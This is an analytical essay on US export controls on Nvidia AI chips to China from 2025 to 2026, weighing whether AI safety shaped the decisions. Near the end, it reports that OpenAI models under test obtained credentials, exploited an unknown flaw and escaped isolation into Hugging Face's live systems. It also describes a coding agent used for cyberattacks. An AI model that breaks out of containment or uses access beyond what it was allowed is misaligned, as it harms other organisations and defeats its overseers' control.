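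A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

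Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant amount as 12 million TPP. That equals

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

Operators must add up the chips in data centres that work together as one system, so they cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 758 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about 130 days, but would need more than ten years for one that takes 10^26 operations to train. A Chinese developer can therefore still rent enough chips for research and modest training runs without anyone needing a licence, but not enough for a new frontier model.

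Larger deals may still be possible. BIS will review applications case by case rather than presume denial, so the effect depends on how many licences officials grant.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see, are also exempt. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. That is plausible, but the same chips can train language models, and some companies do both. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops AI models, so somebody would have to check how it was using its rented chips.

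The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it would still need a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese AI developer. BIS can add more countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

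BIS explained that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons. It also mentioned cyber-espionage, cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It included nothing like the 2025 passage about non-experts, and again left out accidents and loss of control. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Representative Moolenaar welcomed the rule as a way to strengthen national security and protect America's lead in the AI race.

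The new rule restores and extends some of the rental controls lost in the withdrawal, but it removes the classification for model weights. Morrison Foerster lists that classification among the parts of the AI Diffusion Rule that are now gone. BIS had created the control partly because of what non-experts might do with a strong model, and did not replace it.

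## Why were H20 sales stopped, resumed and followed by the H200?

The AI Diffusion Rule mainly affected countries that could already buy American chips. On direct sales to China, the Trump administration was at first stricter than the Biden administration, then reversed itself. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, agreed in July to license them, and in December approved sales of the H200, which does AI arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the H20. Officials justified the stop on military grounds and the later sales mostly on commercial and diplomatic ones. Far fewer chips reached mainland China than the US had approved, mainly because the Chinese government held them back.

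### The H20 in 2025

On 9 April 2025 BIS told Nvidia, by letter rather than a published rule, that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its chip-to-chip bandwidth or a combination of the two. Total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in the 2023 rule, does not include either bandwidth.

Nvidia disclosed the restriction on 15 April. It said officials wanted to address the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which Biden's officials had also written about. The company lost $4.5 billion on H20s and parts it could no longer use, and estimated that it would miss $10.5 billion of H20 sales by the end of July.

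Those missed sales equal 875,000 chips at about $12,000 each, the average price that Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's figures imply. The chips would have added only 7 percent to the compute in China at the end of 2025, because an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. Keeping them out lengthened the American lead by about two and a half weeks, according to the lead formula. It probably did more to limit how many customers Chinese companies could serve than to extend that lead.

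Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and on 14 July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision by saying that China would be getting Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers. He also said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, and that the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which are used in cars and weapons, and had restricted exports in April after Trump raised tariffs.

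In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed AI chip sales to China. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. It also did not limit what a buyer could do with the chips.

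Beijing responded coolly to the July reversal. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. In August officials discouraged companies from buying H20s, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s, or roughly 4,000 chips, in the quarter that ended in October. The reversal therefore let in very few H20s compared with the hundreds of thousands that the April restriction had kept out of China.

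### Trump approves the H200

Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell generation, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). As part of a trade truce, China suspended new restrictions on rare earths for a year.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. He said this would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, and that the conditions would protect national security. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

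AI Frontiers reports that the administration planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the state of the art, which resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had abandoned in 2022. But buying such chips does not put a company 18 months behind. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 does 8-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as the H200, so a company with enough money and electricity can make up much of the difference by buying more H200s. Many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still used H200s in 2026.

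### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Officials had previously reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial. Under the new rule, they would review an application case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. In 2023 BIS had in effect set the ceiling for a data-centre chip at a TPP of 2,400.

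The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is well within both limits. BIS also names AMD's MI325X as an example, and probably set the TPP limit high enough to include it. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, based on AMD's published speed.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The seller's total shipments of a chip to China, measured by TPP, cannot exceed half of its shipments of that chip to American customers. BIS counts American sales from the day the chip first shipped, so Nvidia started with a large allowance.

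The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens customers who rent computing time. The seller must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The seller must also list any intended remote users from China and seven other places.

If a buyer rents out the chips, the conditions also bar the buyer and its renters from sharing the weights of models trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, this would stop a Chinese start-up that rented H200s from publishing its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with theirs. BIS does not discuss that case. It promises to routinely check what sellers certify, by any method it considers appropriate.

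Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the test must take place in the United States. The test checks that the chips are no faster than the seller stated. It doesn't address the safety of the models a buyer might train. But it does bring the chips into the United States. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, and chips going directly from there to China still face a presumption of denial. The government can therefore collect its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, which may avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes.

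In the preamble, BIS mentions maintaining American "technological superiority" and the national security benefits of leading in AI. It says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply capacity, and to keep the sales from using up factory capacity that American customers need. The preamble does not discuss surveillance, cyberattacks or non-experts making weapons, which BIS discussed in the earlier rules. It also does not mention accidents or loss of control.

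That is a much weaker aim than any version of the buffer argument requires. China could catch up with the United States without overtaking it, which would leave American developers no lead to use for safety work.

### Arguments for selling

The administration's main argument was that cutting Chinese companies off from Nvidia chips would help Huawei improve its software. Chinese companies that use Nvidia chips write their programs with Nvidia's tools. If they have to switch to Huawei, their engineers will help find faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei may later sell a complete system to the rest of the world. David Sacks argued that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for it with an older chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Huang telling a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding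 the market would be "a disservice to our country". In early December he was still arguing that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

This argument assumes that Chinese companies can buy chips freely. In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) adds that the total might be under 200,000 and that Beijing wanted companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference.

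Under that policy, Chinese developers would use American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, and Huawei would keep much of the inference market. Because Huawei could not make enough chips, H200s would mostly have added to China's compute instead of replacing Huawei chips, at least for the next few years.

The software argument is stronger over a longer period. Developers who have spent a decade on Nvidia's tools would find it hard to switch, and a future American government could threaten to cut off sales to them. Chinese officials could see this too, which gives them good reason to ration the chips. The threat would also work slowly, because chips Chinese companies already owned would keep running for years.

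Government revenue was another reason. Huang said in 2025 that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion. The H20 arrangement would have raised only about $7.5 million on sales of $50 million. For the H200, a quarter of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales between late July and late October 2026 would be $600 million.

Trade diplomacy probably influenced the timing more than revenue did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in the 2025 trade talks, and both reversals followed talks in which the United States wanted rare earths. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had also put off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs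 Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Magnets for American factories were a reasonable thing to bargain for, and the truce held. But Washington used some of its leverage over chips without asking for any of the safeguards Belfield proposes, such as inspections or shared safety tests.

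### Arguments against selling

Critics of the H20 sales argued that total processing performance (TPP) had become a poor measure of a chip's usefulness to a frontier developer. To teach a model to reason, the developer has it write many attempts at a problem, scores them, and adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Writing the attempts is inference, which H20s do well.

Suppose that this takes 80 percent of the time on H100s, and that H20s do it 20 percent faster but do everything else 6.7 times more slowly. Compared with the same number of H100s, the whole job then takes

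0.8 / 1.2 + 0.2 × 6.7 ≈ 2.0

times as long. Since an H20 cost about half as much as an H100, the developer would get roughly the same amount of this training for its money. For ordinary training it would get less than a third as much. The 80 percent is only an illustration. The example also flatters the H20, because developers usually have a model write many attempts at once, and the H100 gains from that.

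The objection to the H200 is simpler because the chip is good at both training and inference. AsiaOne reports that Chinese chips have yet to match some of its capabilities and that it is especially useful for training when used with Nvidia's software. AI Frontiers accepts that the administration wanted to export chips but criticises how it set the limits. A limit based on American chips rises as Nvidia's chips improve, even if Huawei's do not. AI Frontiers proposes letting China buy only chips no better than those its own companies can make in large quantities, and capping sales so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times China's compute.

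Other critics worried that the Chinese military would use the chips. The January rule forbids military use, but American officials cannot easily check what a chip in a Chinese data centre is being used for. BIS had raised the same difficulty in 2022, when it cited military-civil fusion.

### Safety buffer or military risk?

People worried about AI safety had asked for restrictions on the H20 before April 2025. Amodei wanted a ban in February, and Anthropic repeated the request to the White House in March. When the administration decided in July to allow sales again, Anthropic wrote that selling H20s would squander a chance to extend American dominance in AI. Anthropic was arguing for having a lead, but did not say in that passage that American developers would use it to be careful.

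At the end of July, 20 former officials and policy analysts, including Matt Pottinger, urged Lutnick to reverse the decision. They argued that the H20's strength at inference would help China's frontier developers and its military. Most of them had national security backgrounds, and their argument did not depend on American companies slowing down.

The buffer argument appeared again in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei also compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He made the same comparison at Davos, and it attracted more attention than the buffer argument.

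Politicians who opposed the sales talked almost entirely about national security. In his opening statement at the hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner, and he wanted the door to advanced chips "slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, said in hers that the country needed to rein in unlimited AI development, but that people who disagreed about AI regulation could still agree not to let the Chinese military use American technology. Warren supported both policies that Amodei had combined, regulation at home and chip controls abroad, but presented them as separate causes.

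### What reached China?

By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that these exports were the first deliveries since the approval.

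The US government was still approving new Chinese buyers. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other Chinese companies had received approval to buy Nvidia and AMD chips. The Information also reported that BIS staff were under pressure to speed up approvals. By then, faster licensing could not have increased sales much, because Chinese officials were blocking large shipments.

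In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of the number Washington had cleared each company to buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, and that regulators had suggested Hong Kong. Morrison Foerster notes that American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. But the territory has its own customs border, so a shipment there could count as an export to China in Washington's records while the chips stayed outside the market Beijing was protecting.

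Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. On 17 November Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would have cost $15 billion. Reuters' two sources may have overestimated the stock, or Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold. Either way, probably tens of thousands had officially entered the mainland.

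Bessent was only half right when he said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was developing its own chips. Beijing did want to protect its chip industry, but the companies wanted H200s and had reportedly ordered more than two million by April. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia chips that comply with the export rules. At list prices those would cost over $35 billion, about twice what Chinese companies had spent on H20s.

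Kress also announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, and BIS had announced its new remote-access rule the previous day. On the day of the earnings call, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security.

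Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November and resumed defending licensed sales, while opposition to them was growing in Congress. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that the Senate Banking Committee had authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How much lead would the H200s cost?

AI Frontiers estimates that the January rule could allow sales of up to two million H200s. The table shows how that number, and several smaller ones, would change the compute ratio. It starts from estimates of 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.82 million in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. It counts an H200 as one H100-equivalent and again assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year.

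| H200s added in China | What the number represents | US advantage | Lead from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2025 | 7.9 to 1 | 17.9 months |
| 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 7.8 to 1 | 17.8 months |
| 200,000 | Beijing's reported limit | 7.1 to 1 | 17.0 months |
| 600,000 | Reported stock in Hong Kong | 6.0 to 1 | 15.4 months |
| 1 million | Ten companies buying 100,000 each | 5.1 to 1 | 14.1 months |
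| 2 million | Possible sales under the US cap | 3.8 to 1 | 11.5 months |

The first deliveries shortened the US lead by about three days. Two million chips would shorten it by more than six months, which is as much time as Amodei wanted to spend on safety.

Two million chips would probably shorten the American lead by less than the formula predicts, perhaps by three months, because the measured gap between models is at most half the predicted one. Both countries were also adding chips quickly, so delivering the same number a year later would have shortened the lead by less. If each country had 3.3 times as much compute by the end of 2026, two million H200s would take only two and a half months off the lead the formula predicts.

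Beijing's limit was stricter than the one AI Frontiers proposed. If one counts only lawful imports and Chinese-made chips, the United States could have sold China about 240,000 H200s and kept a ninefold advantage, or 440,000 and kept an eightfold advantage. If one also counts smuggled chips, the advantage was already slightly below eight to one, so the proposal would have allowed no sales.

How China divides the chips also affects what each company can train. If 200,000 H200s each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, they could train a model with 10^26 operations in about two weeks. A company with only 10,000 would need more than nine months. Beijing limited what any one company could train by spreading small batches among several, though it could still tell them to pool their chips.

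## What do the reversals show about the weight safety carried?

The reversals mostly show that safety carried little weight. In 2025 and 2026, companies, members of Congress and at least five government departments argued over chip sales to China, and hardly anyone mentioned AI accidents. Worry about misuse, especially cyberattacks, did influence some decisions, but worry about loss of control had almost no visible effect on the decisions about chips.

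### Four explanations

One explanation is that safety never influenced the decisions, because officials cared about China's military, American industry and trade. If so, we would expect the controls to have tightened and loosened as those interests changed. We would also expect officials to have left dangers that threaten every country out of their stated reasons, even where mentioning them had no downside.

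Safety may instead have mattered to particular people in the Biden administration, who left in January 2025. If so, the reasons for the controls should change at the handover, and policy should stay fairly steady while the same people are in charge.

Another possibility is that safety carried real weight but trade and industry interests outweighed it. If so, we would expect officials to act on safety when little else was at stake and give way when Beijing or a large company objected. We would also expect to find someone inside the government who argued for safety and lost.

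The last possibility is that Trump's officials accepted the dangers but thought selling chips would reduce them. If so, they would have explained how sales make AI safer, or asked Chinese buyers to test their models.

The answer can differ from one danger to another. An official might take AI-assisted cyberattacks very seriously and never think about loss of control.

### The reasons in the rules

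The table compares the reasons BIS gave in its six main rules on AI chips.

| Rule | China's access to compute | Military uses | Cyberattacks | Non-experts making weapons of mass destruction | Accidents or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tighter | Yes | No | No | No |
| October 2023 | Tighter | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| December 2024 | Tighter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Tighter, but never enforced | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
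| January 2026 (H200) | Looser | Only as a forbidden use | No | No | No |
| November 2026 (remote access) | Tighter | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The worry about non-experts appears only in the two rules that BIS issued in Biden's last seven weeks. Trump's officials did not repeat it, even when they tightened the controls again. This somewhat supports the idea that the concern for safety ended when Biden's officials left office, although they had taken more than two years to put that worry in a rule.

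The December 2024 rules also came close to the buffer argument in one respect. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes them as an attempt to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, and Amodei also wanted delay. But BIS regarded Chinese progress as a security risk in itself and did not suggest that American developers should do anything with the extra time.

The AI Diffusion Rule let buyers obtain chips and models if they accepted what a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg called "safety and security mitigations". In practice, these mitigations were guards, cybersecurity and checks on customers.

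The January 2026 rule is the best test of whether Trump's officials thought sales would make AI safer, because it let them attach conditions to sales. None of the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) concerns how a buyer trains or tests its models.

### Why silence in a rule proves little

Every entry in the table's last column is "No", but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The Export Control Reform Act directs the government to restrict exports only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy. It ties national security to goods that would add significantly to another country's military strength. A lawyer drafting a rule therefore has good reason to write about weapons, even if the officials who asked for it also have other concerns.

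A rough calculation shows how little one silent rule should change anybody's mind. Suppose officials who worried about loss of control had one chance in five of getting it into a rule, and officials who didn't worry would never have mentioned it. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that Biden's officials were worried at

0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44 percent

after reading one rule that leaves it out. Biden's officials issued four such rules. If each were independent evidence, the chance would fall to 29 percent. But BIS reuses much of its wording, so the four count for less than that. The one in five is a guess, and a higher figure would make the silence more telling. BIS did find room for terrorists with biological weapons, so the law cannot have ruled out every danger that goes beyond China.

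The presence of a word can also mislead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", but there the term is only the administration's new name for AI. AI researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and many of them fear losing control of such systems.

Officials' public remarks are better evidence than the rules, because the act does not limit what officials can say in public. Lutnick, Sacks and Trump defended the sales by citing trade, market share and jobs. Chhabra, looking back on Biden's controls, talked about coding and cyberattacks, and none of the four mentioned accidents in these remarks.

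### What came just before each decision

| Decision | What came just before |
|---|---|
| April 2025: BIS stops H20 sales | DeepSeek's R1; Anthropic's requests for a ban; rising tariffs |
| May 2025: BIS drops the AI Diffusion Rule | Lobbying by Nvidia and Oracle; complaints from allies |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Huang's meeting with Trump; talks over rare earths |
| December 2025: Trump approves the H200 | Trump's meeting with Xi and a trade truce |
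| June 2026: Anthropic needs licences to offer its strongest models to foreigners | Mythos Preview's success at finding software flaws |
| November 2026: BIS restricts large-scale renting | The Megaspeed scandal; Huang's resignation |

The three months from April to July 2025 are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Trump, Lutnick and Sacks were in office throughout, so a change of officials cannot explain the reversal. A new view of the military danger is also an unlikely explanation, because the H20 was as useful for inference in July as it had been in April. The main change was that Washington was now bargaining for rare-earth magnets.

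Nvidia's lobbying can't explain everything either, because Huang lobbied before both decisions. In early April he attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, and NPR reported that the White House dropped its plan to restrict the H20 afterwards. BIS still sent Nvidia the licence requirement that same week.

Trade and industry considerations usually both favored selling, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. In November 2026, industry pressure was weaker because Nvidia had lost much of its influence, but Trump was about to meet Xi, which was a trade reason to avoid offending Beijing. The administration tightened the rules anyway. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls this the first policy response to the scandal. The timing may also have been a bargaining tactic. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says Trump often threatens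 or punishes China over technology shortly before such meetings.

New AI models affected chip policy less than one might expect. R1 probably contributed to the April 2025 restriction. Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the American lead in July 2026, but BIS issued no new chip rule until the scandal four months later.

An accident that OpenAI disclosed that same July had no visible effect on the chip rules. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts the disclosure. OpenAI had been testing several of its strongest models, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski dislike the description of the models as having "gone rogue" and blame OpenAI's poor isolation. Either way, OpenAI had failed to contain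 its own models, the kind of failure a safety buffer is supposed to give developers time to prevent. In September the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and an incident channel with China, but nobody in the administration publicly connected the accident with chip sales.

### Bessent against Lutnick

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, best shows who argued for what inside the administration. Citing unnamed sources, Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The exchange reportedly took place in the White House Situation Room on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, and Lutnick replied that he would look into it. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation happened.

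Bessent would not discuss the meeting but made the same complaint on television on 13 November. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had all wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*).

Bessent also said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chips "above H100s" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Trump had approved the H200 eleven months earlier. The two chips have the same total processing performance, so Bessent may have been thinking of that measure rather than memory, where the H200 is clearly better.

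Curi and Caputo's sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. By their count, Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Rogelberg cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick also resisted cancelling a $7 billion deal under which Oracle would lease chips to Tencent. Cancelling it would have stopped the shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

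Trump gave a similar explanation on 16 November, suggesting that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Trump said those relations were very good and that he understood both sides. He was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and he had some reason to prefer this explanation, because the alternative was that Lutnick, whom reporters had described as close to Huang, had been protecting Nvidia.

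In a joint statement with the Justice Department, Commerce said it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police a month later. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. This account is hard to reconcile with a *New York Times* report, cited by Curi and Caputo, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler stopped an investigation after Nvidia intervened. Even if the official account is right, it does not explain why Megaspeed stayed off the list for another 17 months.

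Bessent's side won the next dispute. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the remote-access rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury does not normally write export controls, and Commerce seems to have wanted people to know it had not written this one. Lutnick kept his job for the time being and travelled to China with Trump.

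The concern in this case was national security rather than AI safety. Trade seems to have outweighed it for a year, until a scandal made inaction embarrassing. The officials who wanted to act against Megaspeed were worried about smuggling, spying and China's access to restricted technology. Neither Curi and Caputo nor Tang mention any role for CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, which would have been an obvious place to ask about dangerous models.

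### What Congress argued about

Members of Congress who opposed the sales proposed at least five bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China | Left out of the final defence act in December 2025 |
| Chip Security Act | Track exported AI chips to detect diversion | Pending |
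| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to rented computing | Passed the House; not yet law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months | In the Senate committee's 2027 defence bill; not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines and make allies match them | Pending |

The GAIN AI Act went furthest in 2025. Its sponsors, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text. The part of the proposal that protected American chip buyers survived in similar form in BIS's January 2026 rule, which forbids H200 exports that would delay an American customer's order.

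In July 2026 Banks tried again with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he secured in the Senate version of the defence bill, the NDAA (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but Congress still had to agree on one text.

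On 5 December McGuire predicted that Congress would pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including AI OVERWATCH and the MATCH Act. He says AI OVERWATCH would prevent further loosening but would not end H200 sales. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of all immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese factories rely on these machines to print their most advanced chips. He also points to a gap in the existing rules, which do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary inside the United States.

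The supporters' arguments were about China, and loss of control does not come up in any of the statements below. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that renting gave China a way to "sidestep" the controls. Moolenaar, welcoming the November rule on behalf of the Select Committee on the CCP, called China "our foremost enemy". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 3 December, Warren questioned whether Nvidia's licence applications had been honest about the risk that the Chinese military would use its chips. Huang answered that the company had argued the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

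Even Amodei, who fears loss of control, did not cite that risk to argue for the bills. In his June 2026 essay, he calls the MATCH Act and AI OVERWATCH "a good first step" towards keeping democracies ahead, and addresses loss of control in a separate proposal for model testing.

The arguments made for the bill suggest that its supporters thought danger from China would win more votes than danger from AI itself. These arguments do not reveal what the supporters privately believe, because people who want a bill to pass choose arguments they think will persuade others.

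The bills' opponents didn't talk about safety much either. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked Congress to leave chip controls out of the defence bill because they would harm the AI chip industry. If the case for selling chips had rested on making AI safer, its supporters could have cited the several safety advocates who already thought the controls might do more harm than good.

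### Licences for Anthropic's models

The best evidence that the Trump administration took AI dangers seriously is its restriction on two AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

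The reason was apparently the models' skill at hacking. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski write only that the directive was "ostensibly" about cybersecurity and that this ability "reportedly" triggered it.

The directive came no later than 18 June, when the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, dated its research note on it. According to a legal update from the law firm Mayer Brown that month, the department authorised release to specific trusted partners. The worldwide shutdown was temporary, since by November Anthropic was selling a newer Fable model, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. Anthropic may still have needed licences for some foreign customers.

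This decision suggests that the dangers of AI influenced the administration at least once. It cost a leading American company sales and annoyed allies, and the danger extended beyond China, since criminals anywhere could use such a model. In the same month, Amodei welcomed an executive order that moved towards a larger government role in AI.

But an official who cared only about national security could have made the same decision. In September 2025, Anthropic had caught what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Keeping a much stronger model away from such groups is ordinary counterintelligence.

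The directive also did nothing to stop Americans from misusing the models or to check whether the models would obey their operators. As with the chip rules, the law may explain this. Export controls apply to foreigners, so the department could not have used them to restrict an American customer or to order a safety test for its own sake.

In June, Commerce also put off adding DeepSeek and other Chinese companies to the Entity List. So within a few weeks, the department cut British and Japanese users off from an American model and spared Chinese companies that other officials considered security risks. Restricting Anthropic did not endanger a trade truce. One would expect these decisions if the administration gave some weight to misuse, but not enough to risk a quarrel with China.

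### Which explanation fits best?

Military and economic reasons best explain the chip decisions, and misuse was a secondary concern. Biden's officials mentioned cyberattacks in three rules and non-experts making weapons in two of them. Trump's officials apparently acted on the worry about cyberattacks in June 2026, when Beijing had little reason to object. There is no good evidence that loss of control influenced any decision to restrict or sell chips.

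The departure of Biden's officials explains some of the change in wording after January 2025, but not why the Trump administration first restricted the H20 more tightly than Biden had, then reversed itself with the same people in charge.

The idea that Trump's officials allowed chip sales in order to reduce the dangers of AI fits the evidence worst. The one danger they said sales would prevent was a Chinese technology industry independent of the United States, which is a concern about power and markets. They did not claim that Chinese developers would be more careful with American chips.

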